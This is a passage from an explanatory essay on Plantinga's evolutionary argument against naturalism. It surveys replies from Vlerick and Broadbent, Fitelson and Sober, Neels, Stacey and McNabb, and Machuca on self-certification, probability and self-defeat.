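Using a mind to test itself can be like the second check. Vlerick and Broadbent call this *Humean bootstrapping*, after David Hume, because it starts from methods that we can't help using. Psychologists have used human reasoning to discover that human reasoning is worse in some ways than people had assumed, so such tests can count against our reasoning. Vlerick and Broadbent reject the quick argument that our scientific beliefs are true because our minds evolved to track truth. Anyone who accepts its biological premise has already decided to trust science.

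The reply from learning can fail in the same way as that quick argument. Suppose a generation changes 100 of its beliefs, and 40 of the changes are corrections while 60 are new mistakes. Its members hold all the new beliefs, so they will count 100 corrections, as they would whatever the true numbers were. If we judge past beliefs only by present ones, our history of progress is therefore self-certifying, and we can't use it to find out whether the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate.

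Other evidence for the reply is better because it comes from tests that could have gone against it. Radar, for example, could have contradicted the telescopes about Venus. Some results, such as those from the triclosan chains, do count against the reply, which suggests that people didn't design the tests just to flatter themselves.

Such tests can't check beliefs like the tribe's about "tiger creatures", and they work only if people can usually recognise a failed result. People need at least a little trust in their eyes and memory to begin with, and can then build on it.

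The philosopher Ernest Sosa likewise argued that a naturalist can develop a view of her own mind according to which it is well placed to find the truth. Plantinga replied that naturalists can think up such a story, but that telling it does not remove a defeater. This would be a fair reply to a self-certifying history of progress. It works less well against a story that was tested and could have turned out false, because such a story is more than something a naturalist thought up.

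### Is the theist better off?

Fitelson and Sober argue that theists can't answer a completely general doubt either. A theist may say that God is no deceiver and so would not have given us unreliable minds. But the theist has to use a human mind to reach this conclusion, so Reid's remark about the man's own word applies too.

Plantinga would answer that the theist doesn't need to prove anything. In his view, we may trust our faculties until we have a reason to doubt them, and N and E give us such a reason while belief in God does not. If God made people in his own image, he would probably have given them minds capable of knowledge. This is a real difference between the two positions if the theist's estimate is correct.

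Whether theism makes reliable minds likely depends on what God is like. A God who wanted to deceive people, or who valued their comfort or obedience more than their knowledge, would make reliable minds less likely. Theists can reply that they believe in a good and honest God, but then they have added beliefs to make reliable minds probable. The naturalist may want to do the same by adding a theory of how beliefs get their contents. Fitelson and Sober also ask why a good and all-powerful creator would produce minds with so many systematic biases.

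God's own beliefs raise a similar puzzle. Nobody designed God's mind to track truth, so if a mind needs a designer to be reliable, God's beliefs would be in doubt too. The usual answer is that God is all-knowing by nature. That may be consistent, but it implies that a mind can be reliable without a designer.

A more technical difficulty comes from Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*. Many theists, including Plantinga, think that God exists necessarily. If so, the objective probability of naturalism is zero, and on the usual definition

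P(R | N and E) = P(R and N and E) / P(N and E) = 0/0,

which has no value at all. Plantinga could instead mean the degree of confidence that a rational person should have. But then the answer depends on what that person already believes. A naturalist who is 95% sure that the content of her beliefs affects her behaviour gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.87, from the same estimates that gave Plantinga 0.41.

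The first part of this seems weaker. People can reason sensibly about the probability of something that turns out to be impossible, as mathematicians do before they know whether a conjecture is true. Cross thinks Plantinga needs a notion of probability flexible enough to allow this. The second part is harder to answer because it leaves many naturalists with no reason to accept that the probability is low.

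Even if Plantinga is right, his argument can't lead a naturalist to believe in God. Cross points out that someone with a defeater for every belief has one for any argument that God exists, and for any practical reasoning about whether it would be wise to believe. A convinced naturalist would become a complete sceptic and have no rational way to stop being one.

### The same argument about a church doctrine

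In *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Stacey and McNabb (2024), who are Catholics, apply the form of Plantinga's argument to some of his fellow Protestants. *Sola scriptura* is the doctrine that the Bible is the sufficient and uniquely authoritative source of Christian teaching. Some Protestants accept it and also believe that the Catholic and Eastern churches have fallen into serious error. Stacey and McNabb argue that if both beliefs are true, an individual Christian is unlikely to form reliable beliefs about disputed doctrines, presumably because one reader with a Bible can't expect to do much better than whole churches did. These Protestants would then have a defeater for their beliefs about disputed doctrines, including *sola scriptura* itself.

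Stacey and McNabb do not claim that these Protestants must be irrational, and they suggest ways to reply. For example, many early Reformers held that the Bible is clear about everything necessary for salvation, so that even uneducated people can understand it. If that is right, the probability is not low.

This defeater is much narrower than the naturalist's. These Protestants can still use their eyesight, memory and knowledge of ancient languages to examine whether the Bible is as clear as the Reformers said. It is easier to accept that a low probability calls for doubt when people have some way to investigate. The example also shows that this form of argument is not specific to naturalism. Anyone who thinks that most people in their own position get a subject wrong has to explain why they are an exception.

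### Does the doubt undermine itself?

The argument that evolution has made all human beliefs untrustworthy undermines itself, because if its conclusion is right, we have no reason to trust the biology in its premises. The opposite argument, that our minds are reliable because true beliefs help animals survive, requires us to trust those minds from the start. Machuca examines both problems in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*.

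Plantinga considered whether the naturalist could escape his argument because it undermines itself. If the argument makes her doubt her faculties, she should also doubt the argument. She then has no reason left for doubt, so she trusts her mind again and accepts naturalism and evolution, which gives her the same reason for doubt as before. After a few rounds of this loop, Plantinga says, we might give up and think of "joining Hume in a game of backgammon". He thinks she cannot rationally hold a belief that leads her into such a loop.

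The loop shows that she must give up at least one of her beliefs, but not that it should be naturalism. The loop depends just as much on the estimate of P(R | N and E) and on the claim that a low value defeats R. Both are far more doubtful than most of what she believes, so she could reasonably consider giving them up first.

Machuca suggests a more sceptical response. Without believing the debunking argument, a sceptic can show that premises and rules of reasoning that other people accept lead to problems. If careful reasoning about our own reliability always ends in self-defeat or in a circle, the fault may lie in reason itself, and perhaps we should suspend judgment about whether our minds are reliable. Machuca takes this possibility seriously but does not assert it.

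Self-defeat is therefore not a complete answer to the sceptic, who can accept that her own argument fails along with everyone else's. But the two arguments are less evenly balanced than they look. The general argument that evolution made us reliable is viciously circular, as Vlerick and Broadbent say, whereas tests of particular methods can prove the people who run them wrong. A sceptic who is unconvinced by such tests must also distrust the fossils and experiments that support evolution. She then has no evolutionary reason for her doubt, only the worry, much older than Darwin, that we might be wrong about everything. Graham told Darwin that he could not see what evolution added to the case against intuition, and he seems to have been right about a doubt this general.
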